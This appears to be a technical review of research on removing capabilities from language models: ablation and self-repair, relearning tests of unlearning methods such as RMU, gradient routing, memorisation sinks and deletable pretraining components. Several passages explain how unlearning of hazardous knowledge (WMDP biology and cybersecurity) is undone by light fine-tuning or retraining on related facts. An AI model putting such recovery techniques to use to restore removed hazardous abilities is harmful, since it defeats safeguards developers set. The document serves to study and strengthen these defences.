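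One of the two 2026 papers describes backup heads as dormant parts that wake up and the other describes them as counterweights, but they may disagree less than it seems. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls a component a counterweight if its contribution rises as the main signal falls. That definition fits a head that opposes the answer, but it also fits one that copies the answer a little and copies it more when other heads copy it less. The backup heads contributed 0.57 to the score before any ablation, so as a group they look more like the kind that copies a little. The artefact objection is right about some of the rescaling and about the size of many measured effects. It is much less convincing as an explanation of the backup heads, although the detailed evidence for those comes mostly from one task in one small model.

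### Consequences for removing parts

Self-repair makes ablation underestimate how important a part is, and it makes scores for single parts a poor guide to the effect of removing several. The name movers and their backups each seem safe to delete while the other group is present, but deleting both would do almost twice the damage expected from their separate scores.

This is a practical problem for pruning, in which developers delete parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. *HydraHead* (2026) scores attention heads to decide which ones should keep full attention, which can use every earlier position but requires more computation. It holds all later attention outputs at their original values while scoring a head, so that other heads cannot compensate, but still lists backup heads as a possible source of error. The ablation method also matters. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific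 Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts a model down to the parts needed for one task. To maintain performance, it had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Self-repair also doesn't replace deliberate repair of a pruned model. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) adds corrections to make up for what pruning removed. The corrected model scored 58.83 with corrections to the attention layers and 57.00 with corrections to only the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

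Methods that use gradients to find which parts produced a behaviour have a similar weakness. Edin and colleagues prove that when two positions hold the same information, the gradient for either attention score is close to zero, even if the head depends heavily on having one of them. They changed the backward pass to approximate the effect of ablating several scores together, and got the best results so far on a benchmark for locating the parts behind a behaviour. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about research that only needs to separate important heads from unimportant ones, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair will rarely hide them.

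These experiments show that self-repair can occur in models that were never trained for the removal of a part. Every part of the models described here trained on the same text, so several heads had the chance to learn the same job. A component marked for deletion from the start may not have such backups, because developers use gradient routing to prevent this duplication. Ablating ordinary models cannot show whether gradient routing works, or whether the retained weights would still adjust to a component that is always on during training.

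Fine-tuning can also change how much a model repairs itself. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the Mary and John task and tracked the repair of one name mover. Repair rose steadily with further training until an abrupt shift. The study suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but tested neither explanation.

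## Relearning after a capability has been removed

The relearning test measures whether a little more training brings back an ability a network has lost. Ablation doesn't show this, because it measures only what the network can do right after it loses a part. Researchers have mostly applied the relearning test to *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose some knowledge, usually without deleting any part of it. The results also matter for discarded components, because they show how much of an ability can survive in weights that no longer produce it. The test can detect duplication, but not reliance, which concerns tasks the developer wants the network to perform, or compensation, which happens before any retraining.

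### The logic of the test

If a model needs less training to regain a supposedly lost ability than a model that never had the ability needs to learn it, something useful was left in its weights. *Erasure* removes the information from the weights, while *suppression* leaves it there but stops the model from using it.

Relearning speed alone can mislead. Suppose a network predicts g × kᵢ for fact i, and the right answer is always 1. The weight kᵢ stores the fact, and all the facts share the gate g. After training, every weight is 1. A developer can suppress the facts by setting g to 0, or erase them by setting every kᵢ to 0. Either way, every prediction becomes 0.

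If both networks are then retrained on fact 1 alone, in small steps, they relearn it at exactly the same speed, because the prediction is a product and it makes no difference which factor starts at 0. They differ only on fact 2, which is not in the retraining data.

| Network before retraining | Fact 1 after retraining | Fact 2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed by one shared gate | 1 | 0.79 |
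| Erased | 1 | 0 |
| Suppressed by a separate gate for each fact | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, retraining opens the shared gate to about 0.79, and fact 2 returns. The third network still holds fact 2, but retraining on fact 1 does not open the gate for fact 2, so it does not return. The return of held-out facts is therefore good evidence of suppression, but their failure to return is much weaker evidence of erasure.

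### What a sound test controls for

The test needs a *data-filtered baseline*, a model trained on the same data minus the unwanted material. Without one, it is hard to say whether relearning in a hundred steps is fast or slow. Such baselines are expensive, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several with 6.9 billion parameters in *Deep Ignorance*. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on such text, with no visible loss of general ability. Several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after training.

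The models being compared also need equal general ability, because a damaged model relearns slowly too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model after unlearning. The versions with heavy general damage regained little accuracy, which could be mistaken for resistance to relearning. Two versions that had changed mainly on the target material regained 27 and 30 percentage points.

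A third danger is that the test teaches the model the answers again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some evaluations do this by introducing a lot of new information. *BLADE* (2026), for example, presents an unlearning method with very good forgetting scores, then retrains the model on the same facts it had unlearned. The scores get worse, but we can't tell from this whether the model still had the facts or learned them again. Retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on the others avoids this problem.

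Every model should get the same retraining budget, since enough training will teach almost anything. But two retraining sets of equal size may not be equally strong tests. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences grammatically similar to the unlearned text can revive unlearned answers.

### Deeb and Roger's held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that has really lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) is zero:

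I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they estimate it by trying to get the facts back. They divide a set of facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts does not help to guess the others. They unlearn all five groups, retrain the model on four of them, and test it on the fifth. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

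The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. One set of facts was the dates of 20th-century events, and another came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A third came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that the results would not depend on one wording.

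Three unlearning methods were tested: raising the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal state. Each method was allowed to reduce accuracy on retain data by at most 5%. The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was above 88% with all three. RMU left event dates recoverable even when it was strong enough to push accuracy on retain data down to 25%.

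The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much the retraining restored, because guessing among four answers already gives 25%. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 53%, or about 80% of the original margin over guessing. Deeb and Roger also chose the learning rate by accuracy on the held-out group, which inflates the scores a little. Both effects are far too small to change the conclusion for these facts.

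The results differed for a fourth set of facts, random names paired with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Retraining recovered these facts well after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so very little of the knowledge can have come back after those two methods. In an earlier version of the experiment, the facts did seem to return. Removing duplicate names, which a reviewer had asked about, reversed that result, so even a small leak between groups can spoil the test.

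Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and therefore easier to remove. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned knowledge, but if they are right, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the method finds knowledge known to be present. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays, so the first half still contained everything it had learned. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other hidden birthdays brought it back to 83%. They acknowledge that the test could still miss facts hidden in separate places in a model, as in the third network in the table.

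### How RMU suppresses knowledge

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) shows how a model can lose an ability while keeping most of what produced it. Before training, the developer picks a layer, a random direction u and a size c. If a is the original model's state at that layer and a′ the new model's state, the loss is

‖a′ − c·u‖² on forget data + α‖a′ − a‖² on retain data

The first term pushes the state towards the same random vector whenever the text is hazardous. The second keeps the state close to its original value on all other text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms depend on the state at a single layer, so their gradients never reach later layers, and the weights there don't change.

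*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that one person's father was a florist and mother a game developer. If RMU moves the state for both parents to the same vector, the later layers can't tell the parents apart. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this steering lowers the model's confidence in each next word, which explains why its answers are often nonsense.

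The research note *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* tested how much knowledge remained in a model after RMU. It compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RMU, estimated the random vector RMU had added, and stopped the model from writing in that direction. With no retraining, this closed about 71% of the gap in biology scores and 45% of the gap in cybersecurity. The note attributes the rest to a deeper change, perhaps because neurons that had carried useful information now write the random vector instead, but its test of this was inconclusive. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of the accuracy RMU had removed by lightly fine-tuning the model on unrelated text, which cannot have retaught it the answers.

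Other unlearning methods can suppress knowledge differently. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning tends to create neurons that suppress the answer, while the neurons that promoted it stay intact. McGrath and colleagues saw this kind of counterweight in ordinary models, but here unlearning produced it.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies RMU as erasure rather than suppression. It counts an ability as erased if no prompt or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. This definition makes sense for a model behind a company's interface, where users cannot retrain it. But Deeb and Roger cite earlier work that used handwritten prompts to get hazardous answers from RMU models, so RMU may not meet even this standard.

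### What has changed since 2024

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest later demonstration of suppression in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the data-filtered baseline, on the English half only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the baseline's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero, which is about the best result that unlearning through outputs could achieve. But when they retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned much faster at every learning rate they tried. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

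Two models can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in what they can quickly relearn. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. The final step that turns a model's internal state into words can become insensitive to a fact that the state still encodes.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why the knowledge returns so easily. A model's internal states vary a lot along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions. Retraining on some of the facts then moves those directions back, which revives the other facts too. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses after T steps is

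1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore changed the unlearning loss so that it ignores the shared directions, and combined it with an earlier technique that removes such directions from the gradients. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives percentages for the cybersecurity questions. "MLP breaking" trains the model so that its MLP outputs on forget data no longer resemble the original ones.

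| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU, filtered gradients | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU, filtered gradients and new loss | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking, filtered gradients | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking, filtered gradients and new loss | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

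General damage does not explain this progress, because the best combination keeps almost all of the model's general knowledge. The choice of directions also seems to matter, because accuracy after retraining was 37.6% rather than 31.6% when the loss ignored the same number of random directions instead.

It is less clear that the new method erases more, because it moves the changes into directions specific to individual examples. Retraining on other facts would not reverse such changes even if the information were still there. The network with separate gates behaves this way. The comparison also lacks a model trained on filtered data, so it is unknown how much of the 31.6% a model without the knowledge would have reached.

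In other recent work that includes a retrained baseline, the unlearned model still resists relearning less than the baseline does. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slows relearning more than several older methods do, but less than retraining the model without the data. Since 2024, researchers have learned more about why unlearning fails and have made relearning harder, but methods that only adjust a finished model have not clearly matched data filtering. Distilling an unlearned model into a new network is a different approach.

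### Relearning after neurons are deleted

Pruning resembles deleting a component more closely than unlearning does. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the models on the labelling task and tracked which neurons responded to place names.

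Pruning reduced the overall labelling score of DistilBERT, a six-layer model, from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded most to place names fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that took up the concept had often responded to something related before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

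The experiment shows where an ability can reappear, but it is weak evidence that pruning left a copy behind. The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the task again. Lo and colleagues tested neither a comparison model that had never learned the task nor a held-out concept. They also measured each neuron's response by rank, so some surviving neurons would rank highest whatever they had learned.

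The random-pruning control also raises doubts about the choice of neurons. In DistilGPT2, removing the supposed place-name neurons lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. In that model, the selected neurons seem to have mattered less to the task than a randomly chosen half.

### What fast relearning can mean

A model may relearn an ability quickly because its weights contain a hidden copy of it. The model may instead have kept only the supporting skills, just as someone who knows biology picks up virology quickly. Or unlearning may have changed the original mechanism so little that a small update repairs it.

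A data-filtered baseline can rule out supporting skills as the reason for fast relearning, provided the filter removed only the target. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, so their models may also lack neighbouring knowledge that an unlearned model keeps, which could explain some of their slow relearning. Held-out facts are a better control because a model can't work out a random birth year from general knowledge. This control works only for facts, though, and Deeb and Roger note that a skill such as coding is hard to divide this way because practice on some tasks helps with the others.

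The held-out facts return and the model beats the baseline whether it has a hidden copy or a mechanism that is easy to tune back, so neither control can distinguish the two. Equal general ability and a fixed budget make the comparison fair, but don't show which explanation is right.

To learn more, researchers have to intervene without training or look inside the model. Removing RMU's random vector involves no training, so any capability it restores must already have been intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the weights directly and found that supposedly erased knowledge was still detectable there. The knowledge resurfaced even after fine-tuning on other data, and the network tended to return to its original way of encoding it. This points to repair of the old mechanism rather than a second copy, although the study has not established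 whether the same is true of the larger models used in practice. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) adds that, in any such test, a detector counts as recovered only if it distinguishes inputs that contain the feature from inputs that don't, so a higher output on every input is not enough.

For a model whose weights are public, the difference hardly matters, because anyone can recover the ability with little training in either case. It matters more for a discarded component. Deletion destroys the mechanism inside the component, so retraining cannot reactivate it. If facts left out of the retraining data return anyway, the retained weights must have stored duplicates. Faster improvement on the retrained topic as a whole, which is closer to what Roland and colleagues measure, is harder to interpret. The retained weights may still have the connections that fed the deleted component and used its output,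 and these could make a replacement quicker to train even if no copy exists.

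## Why blocking gradient updates does not prevent dependence

Gradient routing stops unwanted examples from updating the retained weights, which could otherwise store duplicates of what a discarded component does. But it doesn't guarantee that the retained weights will work well without the component. Ghosal and colleagues showed that two groups of neurons can come to depend on each other even when no training example updates both.

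### Separating the updates

Ghosal and colleagues trained a language model with about 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained it on 20,000 stories once and on another 100 stories 128 times each. The model memorises the repeated stories, but it also learns general language skills from them, as it does from any story. To isolate the memorised text, the researchers divided the neurons in every MLP block into two groups. Training on repeated stories updated only the "memorisation" neurons, and training on all other stories updated only the "general" neurons.

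Even with all its neurons in place, this model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly higher validation loss (the loss on stories outside the training data). That is not very surprising, since repeated stories made up 39% of the sequences and the general neurons could not learn from them. Deleting the memorisation neurons also raised the validation loss, and the damage grew as training went on. This is more surprising, because deleting them should not affect new stories if they held only memorised text.

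The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient routing, because Ghosal and colleagues tuned it for validation loss before deletion but tuned their own remedy for loss after deletion. They also measured the damage without the brief repair training that Cloud and colleagues use. Better tuning or repair training might have reduced the damage, but neither would explain why it arose.

### How the forward pass creates dependence

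The dependence arises in the forward pass, which gradient masks leave unchanged. In the k + d example, suppose k learns only from ordinary text and d only from repeated text. Both are always active, and the target is 1 for both kinds of text. On ordinary text, the gradient for k is still −2(1 − k − d), which contains d even though this text never changes d. If the two kinds of text alternate in small steps, k and d rise together and settle at about 0.5 each, as they did without blocking, so deleting d reduces the output to about 0.5.

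If 39% of the steps use repeated text, d ends at 0.39 and k at 0.61. In either case, k stops improving because the error has reached zero, and k gets no signal that d, which produces part of the output, will be discarded.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, by Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), gives independent evidence that a shared prediction is enough to create dependence. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share no weights. Developers can train each network on its own error, or train all of them together on the error of the average. When Jeffares and colleagues dropped random members from trained ensembles on four tabular datasets, the error rose only a little if the members had been trained separately, but greatly if they had been trained together.

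The jointly trained members had learned to make errors that cancelled, with one predicting too high and another too low. Correcting each member's constant bias typically removed about half of the disagreement between them. The same can happen in the k + d example, since k = 3 and d = −2 also add up to 1. Deleting d would then cause a much larger error than in the even split.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same mechanism by considering what happens when training continues after an ablation. In a well-trained linear model, the remaining error is uncorrelated with a feature the model already uses. Once an exact ablation removes that feature, the error correlates strongly with it, and training immediately starts to rebuild it. With k and d at 0.5, deleting d changes the gradient for k from 0 to −1. This is why a short repair on wanted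 text can work quickly. It is also a reason to keep unwanted text out of the repair data, since the retained weights would otherwise start learning whatever the deleted component had supplied.

### The co-adaptation theorem

Ghosal and colleagues prove that this dependence arises in a simplified network with two linear layers. The first layer stays fixed, and the second starts at zero and consists of general weights, W_gen, and memorisation weights, W_mem. The memorised example updates only W_mem, and all the others update only W_gen. Training minimises squared error. They then delete W_mem and compare the result with a network trained on only the other examples, in the same order.

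Until the memorised example appears, the two sets of general weights are identical. Afterwards they differ by

−γ Σᵢ (W_mem sᵢ) sᵢᵀ Π (I − γ sⱼsⱼᵀ)

where γ is the learning rate, the sum runs over the ordinary examples sᵢ that follow, and the product runs over the examples sⱼ that come after sᵢ. The important term is W_mem sᵢ, which is what the memorisation weights add to the prediction on an ordinary example. The general weights learn to make up only the rest. The product describes how later steps gradually alter each of these effects.

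From this they derive a minimum difference between the predictions of the two networks after N further steps:

difference ≥ N γ (1 − γ)ᴺ c² ‖x‖

Here x is the input and c is the smallest overlap between any two examples, which the theorem assumes is positive.

Ghosal and colleagues say their analysis predicts more co-adaptation with more training, as in the experiment. The bound supports this only up to about 1/γ steps, after which it shrinks towards zero. The true difference can keep growing even while this lower bound shrinks. Suppose d has already reached 1 and stays there, and each step on ordinary text removes 1% of the remaining error. With d present there is no error, so k stays at 0, while in a network without d it would climb towards 1.

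| Steps on ordinary text | True difference in k | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The proof of the bound also assumes that any input built from the training examples overlaps with every one of them, but a combination of two overlapping examples can be at right angles to one of the two. The bound leaves out the size of W_mem, so it is positive even when W_mem is zero and the networks are identical. The expression for the difference in weights doesn't rely on either step and is the better argument for the mechanism.

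The difference in that expression also vanishes if the memorisation weights contribute nothing on ordinary text, which suggests a fix. Suppose ordinary text needs a prediction of 1 and repeated text a prediction of 2. The kept weights contribute k to both, while the memorisation weights contribute d on repeated text and 0.1d on ordinary text. Training settles at k = 0.89 and d = 1.11, so deleting d lowers the ordinary prediction from 1 to 0.89. If d were fully off on ordinary text, k would reach 1 and deletion would do no harm there. Shilov and colleagues do this by setting the component to zero on retain data.

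### Why ordinary training mixes memorised text with general skills

An alternative that might avoid these problems is to train normally and then find the neurons that hold the memorised text. Ghosal and colleagues tried two established ways of locating them. With both, removing repeated natural stories harmed the model more than removing random strings of tokens that had been added to stories. Natural stories are the more realistic case for copyright or privacy.

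The paper explains this with a second theorem, again about a linear network. Suppose that a repeated text has four features, each with a value of 1. Three also occur in other text, and the fourth is unique to this one. To memorise the text, the network has to raise its prediction by 2. It could add 2 to the weight of the unique feature, which would be easy to remove later, or add 0.5 to the weight of each of the four features. The squares of the changes add up to 4 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

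From a suitable starting point, gradient descent in such a network converges to the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. It therefore won't reach the separate solution if a spread-out one has a smaller sum. In the theorem, the separate solution adds the full squared size of the required change to the sum. The spread-out solution divides the change among a new direction and the directions the network already uses for general skills.

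The theorem assumes that the spread-out solution exists and still fits all the other examples. It also assumes that the existing weights are small, because enlarging an already large weight adds a lot to the sum of squares. So the theorem shows how entanglement can arise, but not how common it is in real language models.

### Dropout tied to the identity of a text

The remedy grew out of work on images by Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. In each layer, some neurons were always on, and each image also had its own small set of extra neurons that came on only for that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the extra neurons.

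| Dataset | Correctly labelled images, before → after | Wrongly labelled images, before → after | New images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The score for wrongly labelled images is how often the network gave the wrong label it had been taught, so a network that recognises the true object should score close to zero. Most of the images counted as correctly labelled that the network got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled. Standard dropout did not separate out the wrong labels, since a network trained with it still gave 99.5% of them.

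Ghosal and colleagues adapted the method to language models and called the extra neurons *memorisation sinks*. In their TinyStories model, 70% of the neurons in each MLP block are shared and always on. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each story's identifier determines which 30% of the pool is on, so the same sinks come on whenever the story is repeated. Their version blocks no gradients, so the shared neurons can learn from the repeated stories too. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

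This limits reliance because the shared neurons are trained with different combinations of sinks. The sinks also have little chance to learn general skills. With 4,096 neurons in a block, about 2,870 are shared and 370 sinks are on at a time. If every neuron learned a general skill equally fast whenever it was on, as the weights do in the k + d example, the active sinks would contribute only about 4% of that skill. However, unlike deployment-configuration training, the method never trains the model with the whole pool off, and Ghosal and colleagues do not prove that the remaining reliance is small.

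Each repetition of a story also updates the shared neurons, but they don't keep a duplicate of what the story's sinks store, because updates from other stories partly overwrite it before the next repetition. The story's sinks are off for most other stories, so less of what they store is overwritten.

Suppose a story needs a total of 1, with s in the shared neurons and m in its sinks. Each time the story appears, s and m each grow by half the remaining error. Between appearances, s loses half its value and m stays the same.

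| Appearance of the story | s just afterwards | m just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 3rd | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 0.96 |

As m grows, less error remains to correct, so the shared neurons relearn less than they forget. If the sinks also lose a tenth of their value between appearances, s settles at about 0.17 and a partial duplicate remains. The separation therefore depends on how well the sinks are protected.

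A third theorem applies a similar argument to a linear layer. Each repetition of a sequence strengthens its memorisation and each step on other text weakens it, but in the sinks the weakening is multiplied by the share of other texts for which they are on. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of such forgetting in the ordinary training of the Pythia models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, they report that updates from other text conflict with those from repeated sequences and cause forgetting, which explains why such sequences need so many repetitions.

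### Results with memorisation sinks

With the sinks removed, the TinyStories model had about the same validation loss as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and a lower loss than a model trained without the repeated stories. The model therefore kept what it had learned about language in general from the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues switched off the sinks in all their evaluations, so they don't report how much removing the sinks raises the loss. A large increase seems unlikely, though, because the model without sinks does about as well as an ordinary one.

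The separation was incomplete. An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories, reaching a loss close to zero on them. Removing the sinks raised the loss on those stories to only about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons probably still held part of the text. Late in training, the loss on these stories with the sinks off began to rise, as it would if the shared neurons were forgetting what they had learned early on.

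In a separate run, a single story appeared in training every 40 steps. The ordinary model's loss on that story repeatedly fell and rose as the model learned and forgot it. The swings were smaller with sinks.

Larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general collection, and a small part from 5,000 TinyStories documents repeated during training. In ordinary training, the loss on these documents fell to about a two-hundredth of the loss on new stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap in both models. Validation loss was comparable to that of ordinary training with repetition, and as good as or better than that of models trained on each story once. These training runs were short by current standards, and closing half the gap still leaves a good deal of memorisation.

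Further small-scale tests support the forgetting explanation. The method worked best when 30% of the pool was active for each story and failed at 70%, where the sinks get little protection from other text. The method raised validation loss more in smaller models.

A repeated story also needs the same identifier each time it appears. When Ghosal and colleagues gave repeated stories random identifiers, the method tolerated this in up to 10% of cases but isolated memorised text much less well at 50%. When a story has the wrong identifier, most of its own sinks are off, so the error is large again and the shared neurons relearn the story. In the larger models, each identifier was computed from the exact tokens of the document. This takes little compute, but two copies that differ by one word would get unrelated identifiers. A web corpus with many near-copies could therefore have far more than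 10% inconsistent identifiers unless the developer groups the near-copies beforehand.

None of these experiments included a relearning test or an adversarial search for prompts that bring the text back, so they are weak evidence about how much of the text the shared neurons still contain. Ghosal and colleagues also removed the whole pool every time and left the removal of single documents for later work.

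### Removing one source at a time

In that later work, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assign sinks to sources such as single articles or groups of related documents. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for seven passes over about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP block had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. To unlearn an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article.

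The test used fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the likelihood of the right answer with the average likelihood of plausible wrong ones. A comparison model was trained without the target articles. Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts that the comparison model could not predict. It preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere, as well as some that appeared in only one article but that the comparison model could still infer. Two unlearning methods applied to a finished model damaged facts from related articles about as fast as they removed the target facts.

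A second experiment included the tests missing in 2025. Ghosal and colleagues trained one model on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, which had their own set of sinks, and another on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the first model matched the second in its loss on the books. An automated search for prompts that make a model reproduce the books' text worked no better on the first model than on the second. The researchers then retrained both models on some of the books' text and measured their loss on the rest. The two improved at nearly the same rate, whereas an ordinary model that had unlearned the books recovered within 10 steps.

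This is much stronger evidence against duplication than the 2025 results, because it combines held-out text with a data-filtered baseline. It still comes from only one set of books in one fairly small model. In a further test on a quarter of Wikipedia, some leakage appeared when the sinks of different articles overlapped more. The gap to the retrained model widened slightly, as expected from the forgetting argument. Giving each article more sinks let the model learn more facts without making them consistently harder to remove.

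The results give less evidence about whether the shared neurons rely on the sinks. The model averaged 0.560 on four general tests, against 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size, so the design did not harm general ability. But another source's sinks were always on during the unlearning tests, so the 500 shared neurons might still need some set of sinks to work well. Removing the whole pool could reveal a dependence that swapping one set for another does not.

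Swapping also leaves the article's weights in the model. Swapping may be enough for a company that controls access, but anyone who has the weights could switch the old sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead permanently set those neurons to zero. Removing one article this way also removes, on average, only about 1.25 of any other article's 100 sinks. But because the sets are random, the losses add up quickly, and about half of the pool would be gone after 55 such removals.

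## Pretraining language models with a part meant to be deleted

Some developers want to remove a whole subject, such as virology, from a language model rather than single texts. Three methods pretrain a model with a part set aside for the subject and delete that part afterwards. Expand, Route, Ablate (2024) repairs the retained weights after the deletion, while SGTM (2025) and GRAM (2026) train them to work alone from the start. All three leave the part on for some of the training text so it can absorb unwanted knowledge from unlabelled examples.

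### Expand, Route, Ablate

In ordinary training, the gradient at a unit is the sum of what comes back from every later unit it feeds. Gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues define it, multiplies each of these contributions by a weight α that can differ from one training example to the next:

routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the update along that path, and a negative α reverses it.

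*Expand, Route, Ablate* applies this to language models. The developer adds neurons with random weights to some layers and trains the enlarged model from scratch. In this routing step, the original neurons in those layers have a lower or even negative learning rate on chosen tokens in the forget data. The developer then deletes the added neurons and trains the rest very briefly on retain data.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The added part was 64 neurons in each of the first five layers. They routed a word more strongly the more typical it was of the forget stories, so "tree" got full routing and "mom" almost none.

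A control model had the same extra neurons but no routing, and deleting them made almost no difference, so the routing had caused the forgetting. The routing also harmed the retained weights, roughly in proportion to the amount of text routed. After deletion, the model continued an opening about a kind girl named Lily by writing that she "saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

Reliance was much clearer in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They measured the loss on general educational web text and on biology texts that accompany the WMDP test.

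| Text | Loss, full model | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |
| Virology set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology set without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |

The deletion raised the loss on general text by 1.939, more than it raised the loss on virology. The model's perplexity rose from the equivalent of choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens to about 130. Cloud and colleagues then trained the model for 32 steps on general text, which reversed almost all of the damage. The retained weights probably still held the model's knowledge of general English but had adjusted to the output of the neurons that were now missing, since 32 steps is hardly enough to relearn general English.

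The last column also includes a relearning test, in which the model trained for 20 steps on two virology texts and its best score was kept. Virology stayed further from its starting point than general text did, and leaving out the routed tokens hardly changed this, so the model had not merely stopped predicting 20 words. But training on two repeated texts teaches much less than 32 steps on varied web text, which may explain some of the difference between 0.182 and 0.032. There was also no model trained on filtered data to compare with.

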